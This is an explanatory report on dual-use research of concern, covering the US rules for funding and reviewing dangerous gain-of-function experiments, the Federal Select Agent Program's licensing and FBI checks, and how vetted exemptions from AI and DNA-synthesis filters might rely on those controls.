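# Dual-use research of concern and licensed exemptions from biological safeguards

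## What is dual-use research of concern, and what would a licensed exemption be?

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life sciences research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The standard example is research on the H5N1 avian influenza virus, or bird flu. In the early 2000s, more people began catching the virus from close contact with birds. The estimated death rate among known cases was about 60%, compared with roughly 1.1% in one estimate for COVID-19 in the United States. The virus did not spread easily between people. In 2011, a dispute broke out over two projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that examined how it might spread by the respiratory route.

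The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, sets out the arguments for and against this research. Influenza viruses keep changing, and scientists who know which traits let an animal virus spread among people can watch for those traits in the field. Health agencies can then decide earlier which vaccines to prepare and stockpile. But an attacker could use the same knowledge to make a virus that spreads among people, and an altered virus could accidentally escape from the laboratory and start a pandemic.

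Much of the disagreement is about whether safer work would bring the same benefits. Critics point to universal vaccines, faster vaccine manufacture and experiments on less hazardous stand-in viruses as alternatives. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports virologists' reply that stand-ins often fail to show how the real virus infects a host or persists. Accident statistics cannot settle the matter because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the United States has no single collection of data on laboratory incidents.

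Governments have responded by reviewing risky projects and licensing the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Some companies whose products could help an attacker, including synthetic DNA makers and AI developers, have added filters to those products. The filters also block honest scientists. A licensed exemption would lift a filter for vetted scientists while keeping it in place for everyone else.

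### The terms

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines dual use research as research done for legitimate purposes whose products or findings people can use for good or harm. Much of biology fits that definition, but dual use research of concern (DURC) is a much narrower category. A project counts as DURC if one can reasonably anticipate that its results, "with no, or only minor, modification", could seriously threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

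Two conditions narrow that definition. "Reasonably anticipated" means that specialists would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but very improbable. The words about minor modification exclude findings that would need long further development before anyone could misuse them. The definition applies to the research regardless of the researcher's motives, which are presumed to be good.

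Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. In routine molecular biology, the term covers standard techniques for finding out what a gene does. Engineering a bacterium to produce insulin is a gain of function, and it is uncontroversial. The dispute is over research that makes pathogens more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. Gillum and colleagues describe how the phrase has become a catchall for both kinds of research, which confuses the public debate. Gain-of-function research also differs from DURC, which is defined by what somebody else could do with the result rather than by a change in an organism.

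Whether a study is restricted can depend on exactly how the restricted category is defined. In one NIH-funded project, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology combined parts of several bat coronaviruses. Critics say that a 2014 US funding pause on certain gain-of-function work should have covered the study. Defenders answer that the study did not make the virus more transmissible, since the original could already infect human cells. NIH reportedly sided with the defenders, according to the Congressional Research Service.

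Biosafety is the use of practices, equipment and containment to prevent accidents in which a pathogen infects laboratory staff or escapes. Biosecurity is the prevention of theft and misuse. The current federal definition, in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), extends biosecurity to information as well as pathogens and materials. This is important for DURC because locking up a virus does not prevent the misuse of a published method.

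### The Fink report and the advisory board

The US debate about security review for ordinary biological research took shape after 2001, when anthrax attacks followed those of 11 September. According to government statements, the culprit was most likely a US-based microbiologist who had obtained the strain from a culture collection. *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the episode raised doubts about whether scientists could be trusted and whether their stocks were secure. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 laid the basis for a system that requires laboratories to register before they hold certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and bars some categories of people from holding them.

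Between April 2002 and January 2003, a committee under Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology considered what else the country needed. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published the committee's report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in 2004. Biologists usually call it the Fink report. The committee distinguished the theft of dangerous agents from the misuse of research results. Registration would give some protection against theft, but almost nothing protected against the misuse of results. Rules on genetic engineering protected laboratory workers and the surrounding environment, but no national or international body had the authority or the duty to assess a proposed experiment's potential for misuse.

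The committee therefore proposed review for seven classes of "experiments of concern", namely those that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful;
- help a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which hosts it can infect;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

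Researchers would state on an existing form whether their project fell into one of the seven classes. If it did, the project would be discussed but not automatically banned. Institutional biosafety committees, the local panels that already oversaw genetic engineering, would review projects first. About 400 of these committees had registered with NIH. Harder cases would go to a national committee and possibly to the director of NIH. The National Research Council wanted early review because researchers may have already described their work to colleagues and at conferences by the time a manuscript reaches a journal.

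The committee preferred to let scientists and journals govern publication themselves. It judged that vague restrictions would harm research on biological defence more than the inadvertent publication of a dangerous result would. It also said that a system that only the United States adopted would give little protection, because the techniques and expertise exist all over the world.

The committee also asked for a standing board to advise on all this. The government chartered it in March 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*. At the board's first meeting, on 30 June 2005, the director of NIH told members that their task was to provide guidance on research that could be misused, according to the minutes (NSABB, 2005). The board still exists. According to NIH's *National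 Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, it has up to 25 voting members, from microbiologists to law enforcement specialists, and takes up questions at the government's request.

This board formalized the label "dual use research of concern." According to the NSABB's published answers to common questions, a significant portion of the life sciences may have some dual-use potential, so overseers needed a name for the small subset with the highest potential for harm. Federal policies in 2012 and 2014 then used that name. The July 2026 policy has replaced them and uses a different category, dangerous gain-of-function research, though its list of outcomes includes most of the Fink committee's concerns.

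### Review, licence and filter

The Fink committee proposed project review, in which a committee considers whether the benefits of a single planned experiment justify its risks and what precautions it needs. In the United States, this kind of review is tied to federal funding. It mostly doesn't cover privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector carries out about a quarter of US research on human pathogens.

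A licence applies to a person or a laboratory. The main American example is the Federal Select Agent Program, which governs who may possess, use or transfer the agents on its list. The United States has no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, though the Congressional Research Service treats this programme as a partial exception.

Review and licensing are easy to confuse because both cover the same pathogens. All 15 agents and toxins in the 2014 policy on DURC were select agents, but the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reminded readers that the Federal Select Agent Program did not oversee that policy. The U.S. Government repeated in 2024 that its use of the select agent list created no regulatory link. Registration to hold a virus therefore did not establish that a given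 experiment had passed DURC review, and a favourable review did not entitle anyone to hold the virus.

A filter is part of a tool or product that many people use. A company that makes DNA to order can screen its customers' orders. An AI developer can run a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to a model, or its answers, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The federal government has handled DNA screening in a separate policy from project review. It has so far done less on AI. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the July policy provides for monitoring but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.

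A filter is limited because it works mainly on the request. A question about how a virus enters human cells reads the same whether a vaccine researcher or an attacker typed it. The facts that would tell the two apart, such as the person's employer, their laboratory's registration and the purpose of the experiment, are in the records of review committees and licensing offices.

### What an exemption could certify

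A licensed exemption is permission for a vetted person, laboratory or project to do what a safeguard blocks for everyone else. It relies on project review and licensing to supply facts that the request lacks, but it does not replace them. A virologist with an exemption from an AI developer's filter would get fuller answers from the model, but she would still need a registration to hold a select agent and, where the rules require it, a review before altering the agent.

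An exemption that relies on these older controls has the same gaps. A scientist at a privately funded vaccine company may have no federal review to show. A computational biologist who never handles a pathogen doesn't need select agent registration, but may well have the most use for an AI model.

Whoever grants an exemption has to decide what it vouches for. There are four candidates:

1. Who the user is. Someone has confirmed that the person is real, matches the name on the application and controls the account.
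2. Which institution answers for them. A university, company or public agency confirms that the person works there and accepts some responsibility for what they do with the access.
3. Which project they are doing. Someone has examined the stated purpose, and the exemption covers the help which that project needs.
4. How they behave afterwards. Someone compares the actual use with the stated purpose and can withdraw the access.

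The U.S. Government now requires a version of all four for the riskiest research it will still fund: named personnel, certification by an institutional official, a plan for limiting the risks and a check at least once a year.

Each of the four can hold while another fails. The kind of microbiologist officials suspected after the anthrax attacks would pass an identity check and probably an employment check. An institution may have less control than its signature implies. Gillum and colleagues cite research in which senior, respected scientists often resisted safety requirements.

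Approval of a project can also be unreliable. In October 2024 the same team held a two-day workshop on that year's federal policy for 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants complained that key terms were unclear, and one worried that two institutions would interpret the same rules very differently. The group was small and invited, and the policy had not yet taken effect. But the participants would have had to apply it, and if they could not tell which projects it covered, an AI company that relied on their decisions would have faced the same uncertainty.

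Projects can also change after approval, so only later checks can show whether the work still matches the approved plan. The Congressional Research Service points out that experiments can make a virus more harmful or more transmissible even when their designers did not intend this. If a check finds a problem, a supplier can cancel an order it has not yet shipped, but an AI developer that withdraws a user's access cannot take back answers the user has already read.

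## How do governments decide which hazardous experiments may go ahead?

The United States has the best documented system for judging hazardous experiments, and that system works mainly through federal funding. Since 2012 the U.S. Government has issued five sets of rules for the research it funds, changing its definition of a dangerous experiment during that time. In July 2026 it acknowledged that it would need new legislation to stop the most dangerous experiments at every American institution.

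### From the bird flu papers to a funding ban

The dispute started in 2011 over two H5N1 projects, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each group altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of people. The experiments were already over, so the argument was about publication. The NSABB, the federal advisory board on biosecurity, first recommended leaving out the methods. It changed its advice in March 2012 after examining revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared that year.

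The Dutch government used export law, telling Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his manuscript to an American journal because this would count as exporting sensitive technology. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A district court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether scientists need a licence to publish such results. The licence came at the end of the project, after the altered virus had been made and Fouchier had described the work at a conference.

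From March 2012, US federal agencies checked the research they funded against a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and a list of seven kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy gave a similar duty to the institutions that received the money. A project needed closer review only if it matched both lists. This made the check quick, but an experiment on an unlisted pathogen could escape closer review, however dangerous the result.

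In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed they had killed. A month later, researchers found live smallpox virus in a cold room at a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory. Both incidents deepened doubts about federal oversight, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). That autumn the government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful.

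The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, introduced a new review, usually known as P3CO (potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight). P3CO covered only research involving pathogens with enhanced transmissibility or virulence that were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It did not cover viruses recovered from nature, whatever their pandemic potential.

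In May 2024 the US government combined P3CO and the DURC policies into a single policy, which extended DURC review to all select agents, all pathogens in NIH's highest risk group and most of those in the next group down, as NIH explained to grant holders. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*.

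Two days later the agency withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for such research, according to NIH's *Implementation Update*. Universities had until 30 June to search their existing grants. NIH terminated projects with foreign partners in countries that did not meet US oversight standards, suspended the rest and accepted no requests for exceptions, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. The government released the new policy on 28 July 2026, more than ten months late.

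### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described this as the first explicit prohibition of such work. A project falls under it if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

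1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting useful immunity to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent;
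7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The project must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as heavy losses in agriculture or a surge of patients that impairs the health system. Harm from published information can also count.

The policy has no list of pathogens, so it relies mainly on this condition about consequences to narrow its scope. A biological agent is any microbe, or any component of one, that can harm a living thing or spoil food, equipment or supplies. Both ordinary mould and Ebola virus meet that definition. Mondaq's legal analysis *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes the change as a shift from a system based mainly on lists to one based on risk.

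Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research has no exemption, so officials cannot approve it even for a trustworthy applicant or a secure laboratory. Medical benefits matter only earlier, when someone decides whether a project counts as DGOF. At that stage, the U.S. Government wants the project's potential contribution to vaccines and treatments weighed against its potential harm.

A second category, potential DGOF research, has the same seven outcomes and the same condition about consequences, but a lower threshold. It covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes, meaning that specialists would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. A project with a "substantial risk" of such an outcome falls under the ban. An agency may fund potential DGOF research after an independent body has checked that it is not DGOF research. The government has not put a figure on either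 threshold.

### One proposal, step by step

In a hypothetical proposal, Marta Reyes, a virologist at a state university, asks NIH to fund tests of a new antiviral drug against a strain of H5N1 from dairy cattle. The virus has been spreading in American herds, and GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports 41 confirmed human cases linked to commercial dairy herds by December 2025. Reyes wants an effective drug, but the virus could become resistant to it during the tests, and resistance is one of the seven outcomes.

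Before she applies, Reyes must make the initial judgement of whether her project is DGOF research, potential DGOF research or neither, and sign a written statement of her answer, known as an attestation. She isn't trying to produce a resistant virus, and she thinks the risk of producing one is too small to call substantial. But other virologists would not dismiss that risk, and a resistant bird flu virus could hurt many people, so she attests that the project is potential DGOF research.

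Reyes's university must have an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people who know the life sciences well enough to review such work and have no conflict of interest. She and the committee write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits before she submits the proposal. A designated university official then certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate and truthful.

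NIH reviews Reyes's attestation. If it is considering funding the project, it asks her and the committee for a full assessment and a plan for limiting the risks. The plan can include tighter cybersecurity, restricted access to the laboratory and early warning to journals. It must also include any changes to the experiment needed to keep it from becoming DGOF research. Reyes could offer to use a weakened strain, or to stop at the first sign of resistance. Either change would make the study safer but might make the results less useful, since a weakened strain may not respond to the drug as the cattle virus would.

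The proposal then goes to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole federal government. Its members will be officials and specialists in fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to law enforcement and ethics. Intelligence and defence agencies can give it information. The panel should make a recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable". NIH then decides whether to fund the project.

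The head of a research agency can request an expedited review of no more than 30 days during a declared public health emergency, such as one caused by bird flu, or for research that is critical to national security. The agency must first consult the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the president's national security adviser. In both cases, the potential benefits must exceed the potential risks. Expedited review speeds up the decision but does not lift the ban on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research.

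If Reyes gets the grant, the university committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. If a resistant virus then appears and the work may now meet the definition of DGOF research, she must stop immediately and tell the university and NIH within 24 hours. If she fails to recognize and report the change, she could lose her current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The university faces similar penalties. According to Mondaq's analysis, it also risks liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained through false statements.

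### Private and computational research

Reyes has to take these steps because she wants federal money and plans to handle a real virus. A drug company with no federal funding could run the same study without taking them. The U.S. Government strongly encourages such companies to adopt equivalent checks and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal money later.

Universities that receive federal life sciences funding must also look for potential DGOF and DGOF research that other sponsors pay for, and report it to their main federal funder every year. The policy strongly encourages them to stop any DGOF research they find but does not require it. A federal working group will consider further measures on private research.

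The policy restricts computational work even less. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of novel biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as being of concern. Reyes could therefore use a federal grant to model how H5N1 might become resistant, as long as she did not make the virus. The rules for DGOF and potential DGOF research apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the designed agent.

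The case for this boundary is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and that similar methods help researchers develop vaccines and drugs. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who wants tighter limits on risky research, reports the boundary without objection in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The newsletter writer Fleetwood complains in *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition* that taxpayers will keep paying for the design of new agents. His complaint has some force, because a laboratory that no federal funder oversees could use a published design. The government's own definition of serious consequences also includes harm from information.

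Because of this boundary, a computational biologist who asks an AI developer for an exemption may have only her own attestation to show.

### The record of earlier reviews

The closest precedent for the new review body is the HHS panel that ran P3CO. By January 2023 it had reviewed only three proposals, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The panel's recommendations did not bind the agencies that received them.

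Three proposals in about five years could mean that few scientists wanted to do such work, or that agencies did not refer every project they should have. GAO could not rule out the second explanation. Agencies had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but HHS had given them no standard for interpreting those words. Two agencies could therefore judge the same proposal differently, and HHS could not be sure that it was seeing every relevant case.

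Other projects were outside the panel's remit. P3CO did not apply to one grant that GAO examined, because the research studied potential pandemic pathogens without enhancing their functions. In a draft report, the NSABB warned that focusing on pathogens that are both highly transmissible and highly virulent could cause officials to overlook some risky research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. The board wanted to include pathogens that are at least moderately transmissible.

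GAO recommended that HHS write a standard for "reasonably anticipated" and tell the public more about who conducted the reviews and how. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO later found that it had not acted on either recommendation by December 2025. HHS and other departments usually follow GAO's advice on pathogen research, though, and they carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations it made over about a decade.

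The 2026 policy addresses part of this criticism. One body will now review potential DGOF research for every federal agency. It must name its members and publish an annual account of its recommendations, though it can withhold confidential business information and details that might compromise security. The policy keeps the 2024 test of a non-trivial likelihood. This is clearer than the 2017 wording, but careful reviewers could still disagree about what is trivial.

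The new body is weaker on independence. When GAO assesses oversight, it checks whether the overseer is structurally separate from the organizations it oversees. The agencies that fund the research will set up the new body, and officials will sit on it. Members must have no conflicts of interest, but that rule applies to individuals and does not make the body separate from the agencies whose proposals it will judge.

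Even a fully independent panel would have trouble weighing risks against benefits. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report agreed that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses. One supporter said researchers had used such methods to generate the COVID-19 virus quickly in cell culture and test whether a vaccine worked. A sceptic said that developers respond to threats found in nature, and that a dangerous mutation found in a laboratory may never occur outside it.

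The risks are no easier to measure. In the literature it reviewed, GAO found no illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from this research. One of the eight experts believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Another thought a laboratory accident was possible but considered other explanations plausible too. GAO chose this small group for its range of views, so the disagreement does not show how opinion is divided across the field, but it does suggest that two competent panels could reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal.

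### Researchers who classify their own work

The new system depends on the researcher's attestation. If Reyes had answered that her project was neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research, she would not have needed a risk-benefit analysis or a recommendation from the federal panel. She also had reason to give that answer, since saying it was either could add months to her application and force changes to her experiment.

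Supporters of the policy reply that nobody knows an experiment better than the person who designed it. Wain-Hobson welcomes the decision to make the principal investigator responsible. Reyes's university must also attest that she classified the project correctly, and the funding agency must look for dangerous research that applicants have failed to identify. A deliberately false answer can lead to the same five-year loss of funding as a failure to report.

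These checks are limited because the university also benefits from the grant, the agency sees only what the proposal describes, and the policy does not explain how agency staff should look for misclassified projects.

As a last check, the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. It could audit far fewer, or none. Even at 25%, a false attestation would have a three in four chance of not being audited.

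A random audit is also a slow way to find rare cases. Gene Godbold and colleagues looked at roughly 20,000 papers that use the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract, and only 15 described experiments that met the federal criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research (*Most gain of function research is not dangerous*, 2026). If grant proposals had the same proportion, and every dangerous one carried a false attestation, an auditor would have to read about 1,300 proposals on average to find one. The real proportion could be quite different, because published papers are not a sample of grant proposals. Searching for the phrase would not help much either, since most of the dangerous research does not use it.

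Funders could instead screen every proposal and concentrate on the risky ones. *Risky Business* describes a three-step method from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization. The funder first checks, in minutes, whether a proposal involves high-risk work, such as research on pathogens known to cause epidemics. The funder does not have to accept the researcher's own label, and this check excludes most biology from further screening.

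*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a September working paper from the nonprofit research organization RAND, recommends changing the standard itself. Agencies would adopt an objective and transparent framework with defined criteria for DGOF research, which both human experts and AI systems could use in their reviews. This would address the problem that GAO found in 2023. If Reyes, her university and NIH all applied the same criteria, an auditor could check whether her answer was correct without guessing what she had considered likely.

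Reviewers cannot apply criteria to an experiment that a researcher has left out of the proposal. The criteria may also fail to cover new kinds of danger, as the old lists of pathogens did. Agencies would need to test whether reviewers agree more often when they use the criteria, and researchers have published little about how much reviewers agree now.

An AI developer outside the grant system could take a favourable recommendation from the federal panel as evidence that specialists had examined one project in detail. Few scientists will have such a recommendation, because most biology falls outside both categories. The usual document will be a negative attestation, which shows that the researcher and her university gave an answer and risk penalties if it was false.

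### Too vague or too permissive?

Microbiologists object mainly to the breadth of the definitions. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" and that losing this research would weaken the response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step toward holding other countries to American standards. Within the United States, he would rather invest in safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports similar worries among other infectious disease experts.

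The policy's wording gives grounds for concern. Researchers often adapt a human virus to mice so that they can test drugs in animals. This changes the hosts the virus can infect, which is one of the seven outcomes the policy lists. Whether such a project is restricted depends on whether it could cause significant harm to society, and a cautious university may avoid the project rather than seek a ruling. The government answers that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or defences against biological weapons. But it remains unclear how a researcher should classify an early experiment that might lead to a vaccine many years later.

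The policy is also inconsistent about what happens after a successful review. Its table of categories allows potential DGOF research to receive funding, but its definitions describe the plan for limiting risks as "not a plan on how to allow" DGOF or potential DGOF research. Taken literally, that definition would require Reyes to change her study until it no longer belonged in the category that made it eligible for review. NIH could resolve this by stating in its guidance how much risk may remain after the changes.

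Other critics think the policy permits too much. Fleetwood points out that potential DGOF research covers the same seven outcomes as the banned category and can still receive federal money. He concludes that the government will continue to fund experiments that make pathogens more harmful, but his conclusion leaves out the threshold for the ban. An agency may not fund a project that aims at one of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if serious harm to society could follow. An approved project must stop if it may have crossed that threshold.

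His objection is stronger if one doubts the reviewers, who could class a dangerous project as "potential" because nobody has defined how much risk is "substantial". Wain-Hobson agrees there is a grey zone but thinks case-by-case review is the right way to handle it, because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do.

Both groups of critics worry about how reviewers will interpret the same few words. If reviewers treat a small chance of resistance as substantial, Reyes loses her drug study. If they count only a much larger chance as substantial, projects that Fleetwood expects the ban to stop will receive funding. The review body's first decisions will show more clearly than the policy which projects are allowed, provided its annual reports explain the reasoning and don't just count the outcomes.

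### What exists so far

The policy has not yet restarted any of the paused research. NIH will lift the suspension and process potential DGOF proposals only when the review body and the agencies' guidance both exist, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In early September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the research as paused. The deadlines run from 20 July 2026, the date on the policy:

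| Time allowed | Approximate date | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 18 October 2026 | The independent review body |
| 120 days | 17 November 2026 | Guidance from funding agencies; the list of entities of concern |
| 180 days | 16 January 2027 | University review committees, designated officials and staff training |

The due date for the guidance is unclear because one part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to write it and another gives them 180. NIH is working to the 120-day deadline. If other agencies take 180 days, some universities will have to finish their own arrangements on the day they receive the guidance.

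Some universities have started setting up their review procedures without waiting for the guidance. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page already gives researchers an address for questions to its institutional review entity. Universities must have their procedures in place before they can send a potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) proposal to a federal agency, so those that wait for the guidance may have to hold such proposals back.

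## How are people and laboratories licensed to hold dangerous pathogens, and has it worked?

Marta Reyes, the virologist in the hypothetical H5N1 proposal, needs a grant to test her drug. Because her virus is a select agent, her university must also register with the Federal Select Agent Program before she can start. The July 2026 policy leaves that programme's rules in force. Unlike the funding rules, they also apply to private companies, and breaking them can be a crime.

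Two agencies run the programme. CDC oversees agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture oversees those that threaten animals and plants. They share responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals, such as the anthrax bacterium.

### Registering a laboratory

To register, the university first submits a form listing the agents it wants to hold, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. It also names a responsible official, defined in the federal rules (eCFR, *Select Agents and Toxins*) as a person with the authority and control to ensure compliance. Inspectors then check on site that the rooms and records match the form. If everything is in order, the university receives a certificate for that work in those rooms and must normally renew it at least every three years.

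A change of plan can require a change to the registration. Officials approved 960 such changes in 2024, 551 of which altered the aims or supporting documents of approved work, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for that year. The government's database therefore holds a fairly current account of who works with which agent and why. But an AI developer could not look Reyes up in it, because federal law exempts the details of specific registrations from freedom of information requests. She would have to supply proof herself or have her university vouch for her.

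New applicants can wait years. Of the 15 new applications that officials considered in 2024, 12 dated from earlier years, and one of the seven they approved had arrived in 2019. Applicants may have caused some of the delay, since a laboratory must be ready for inspection before it can pass.

Registered scientists still need the programme's separate approval to make certain select agents resistant to useful drugs, to work with genes for the most lethal toxins, or to combine parts of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. Officials received two such requests in 2024 and approved both.

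### The FBI records check

Reyes, the responsible official and everyone else who will have access must pass a security risk assessment. Despite its name, this is an electronic records check. A group at the FBI looks for evidence that the applicant is a "restricted person", which in federal law means someone who:

- is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or has a conviction for one;
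- is a fugitive from justice;
- uses illegal drugs;
- is in the United States unlawfully;
- has a formal finding of mental incapacity, or a committal to a mental institution, on record;
- is a citizen of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident;
- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces;
- belongs to a terrorist organization or acts for one.

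If the FBI finds a match, the programme must deny or revoke access, according to a Federal Select Agent Program policy statement. Officials may also refuse anyone a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of acting for a foreign power. Otherwise, they approve the person for three years. The check does not assess whether Reyes is honest, emotionally stable or good at her job.

Under the U.S. Code, a restricted person who possesses, ships or receives a select agent faces up to ten years in prison, according to a 2019 U.S. House committee report. Anyone else who knowingly holds or transfers one without the required registration faces up to five years, according to *Possession by Restricted Persons*, PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing the toxin ricin because the statute had for some years referred to an outdated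 list. Congress corrected the reference the following year.

For less serious breaches, officials can agree on a plan of corrections with the institution. They can also suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it to investigators who can seek civil fines.

### Extra checks for the most dangerous agents

Since 2012 the government has placed the agents it considers most attractive for deliberate misuse in a separate class, Tier 1, which includes the microbes that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Register, 2012), the rule that created the class, required institutions to assess people before giving them access. Bird flu is not in Tier 1, so Reyes would not face this assessment, but a colleague who studied anthrax would.

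The institution designs and runs the assessment itself. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests using criminal, employment and education records, some of which the personnel office may already hold. After a person gains access, the eCFR requires the institution to keep assessing them. Staff must have a way to report incidents or conditions that could affect their own or a colleague's ability to work safely with the agent and protect it from theft.

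These checks can catch things that a search of federal records would miss, such as a false employment history or threats against a colleague. They also depend heavily on the institution. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Security*, inspectors ask whether the institution has carried out the assessments in its own plan, but an institution could follow its plan and still misjudge someone.

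### The figures for 2024

In July 2026 the annual report for 2024 was still the latest on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, the official list. Its main figures are:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions at year end | 230, including 119 registered for Tier 1 agents |
| People with approved access at year end | 8,902 |
| People barred after the FBI check | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
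| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273, including 83 from registered institutions |

The 18 refusals compare with 4,210 approvals, including renewals. Of the 18 people refused, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had a formal finding of mental incapacity. Four people appealed and none succeeded. Eighteen was a typical total, since the FBI had identified between 10 and 30 restricted people in each of the previous nine years.

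The reasons for refusal give little sign of how many would-be attackers the check stops, because an applicant with an old fraud conviction may be no threat and someone planning an attack may have no record. In 2024 nobody was refused for belonging to a terrorist organization. This could mean that no terrorist applied, perhaps because the check deterred them, or that the FBI did not recognize those who did.

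Officials attributed eight of the nine losses to poor record keeping, such as using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the institution found its missing material after notifying the FBI. These explanations make theft seem less likely, but they raise doubts about the accuracy of the inventories. Even an accurate inventory is a weaker safeguard for microbes than for something like plutonium, because microbes multiply and a correct count of vials does not prove that nobody has taken any.

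"Release" is also a broad term that includes a needle injury or a spill outside a safety cabinet, even if nothing leaves the building. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases. Many of these are hospital or diagnostic laboratories, whose staff may handle a patient's sample before anyone knows that it contains a select agent. None of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after releases became ill, and 876 of them were at unregistered laboratories.

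Researchers at a registered laboratory know what they are handling and can wear the right protection from the start, while a hospital technician often does not know. The evidence above therefore does not show that registration makes a laboratory many times safer.

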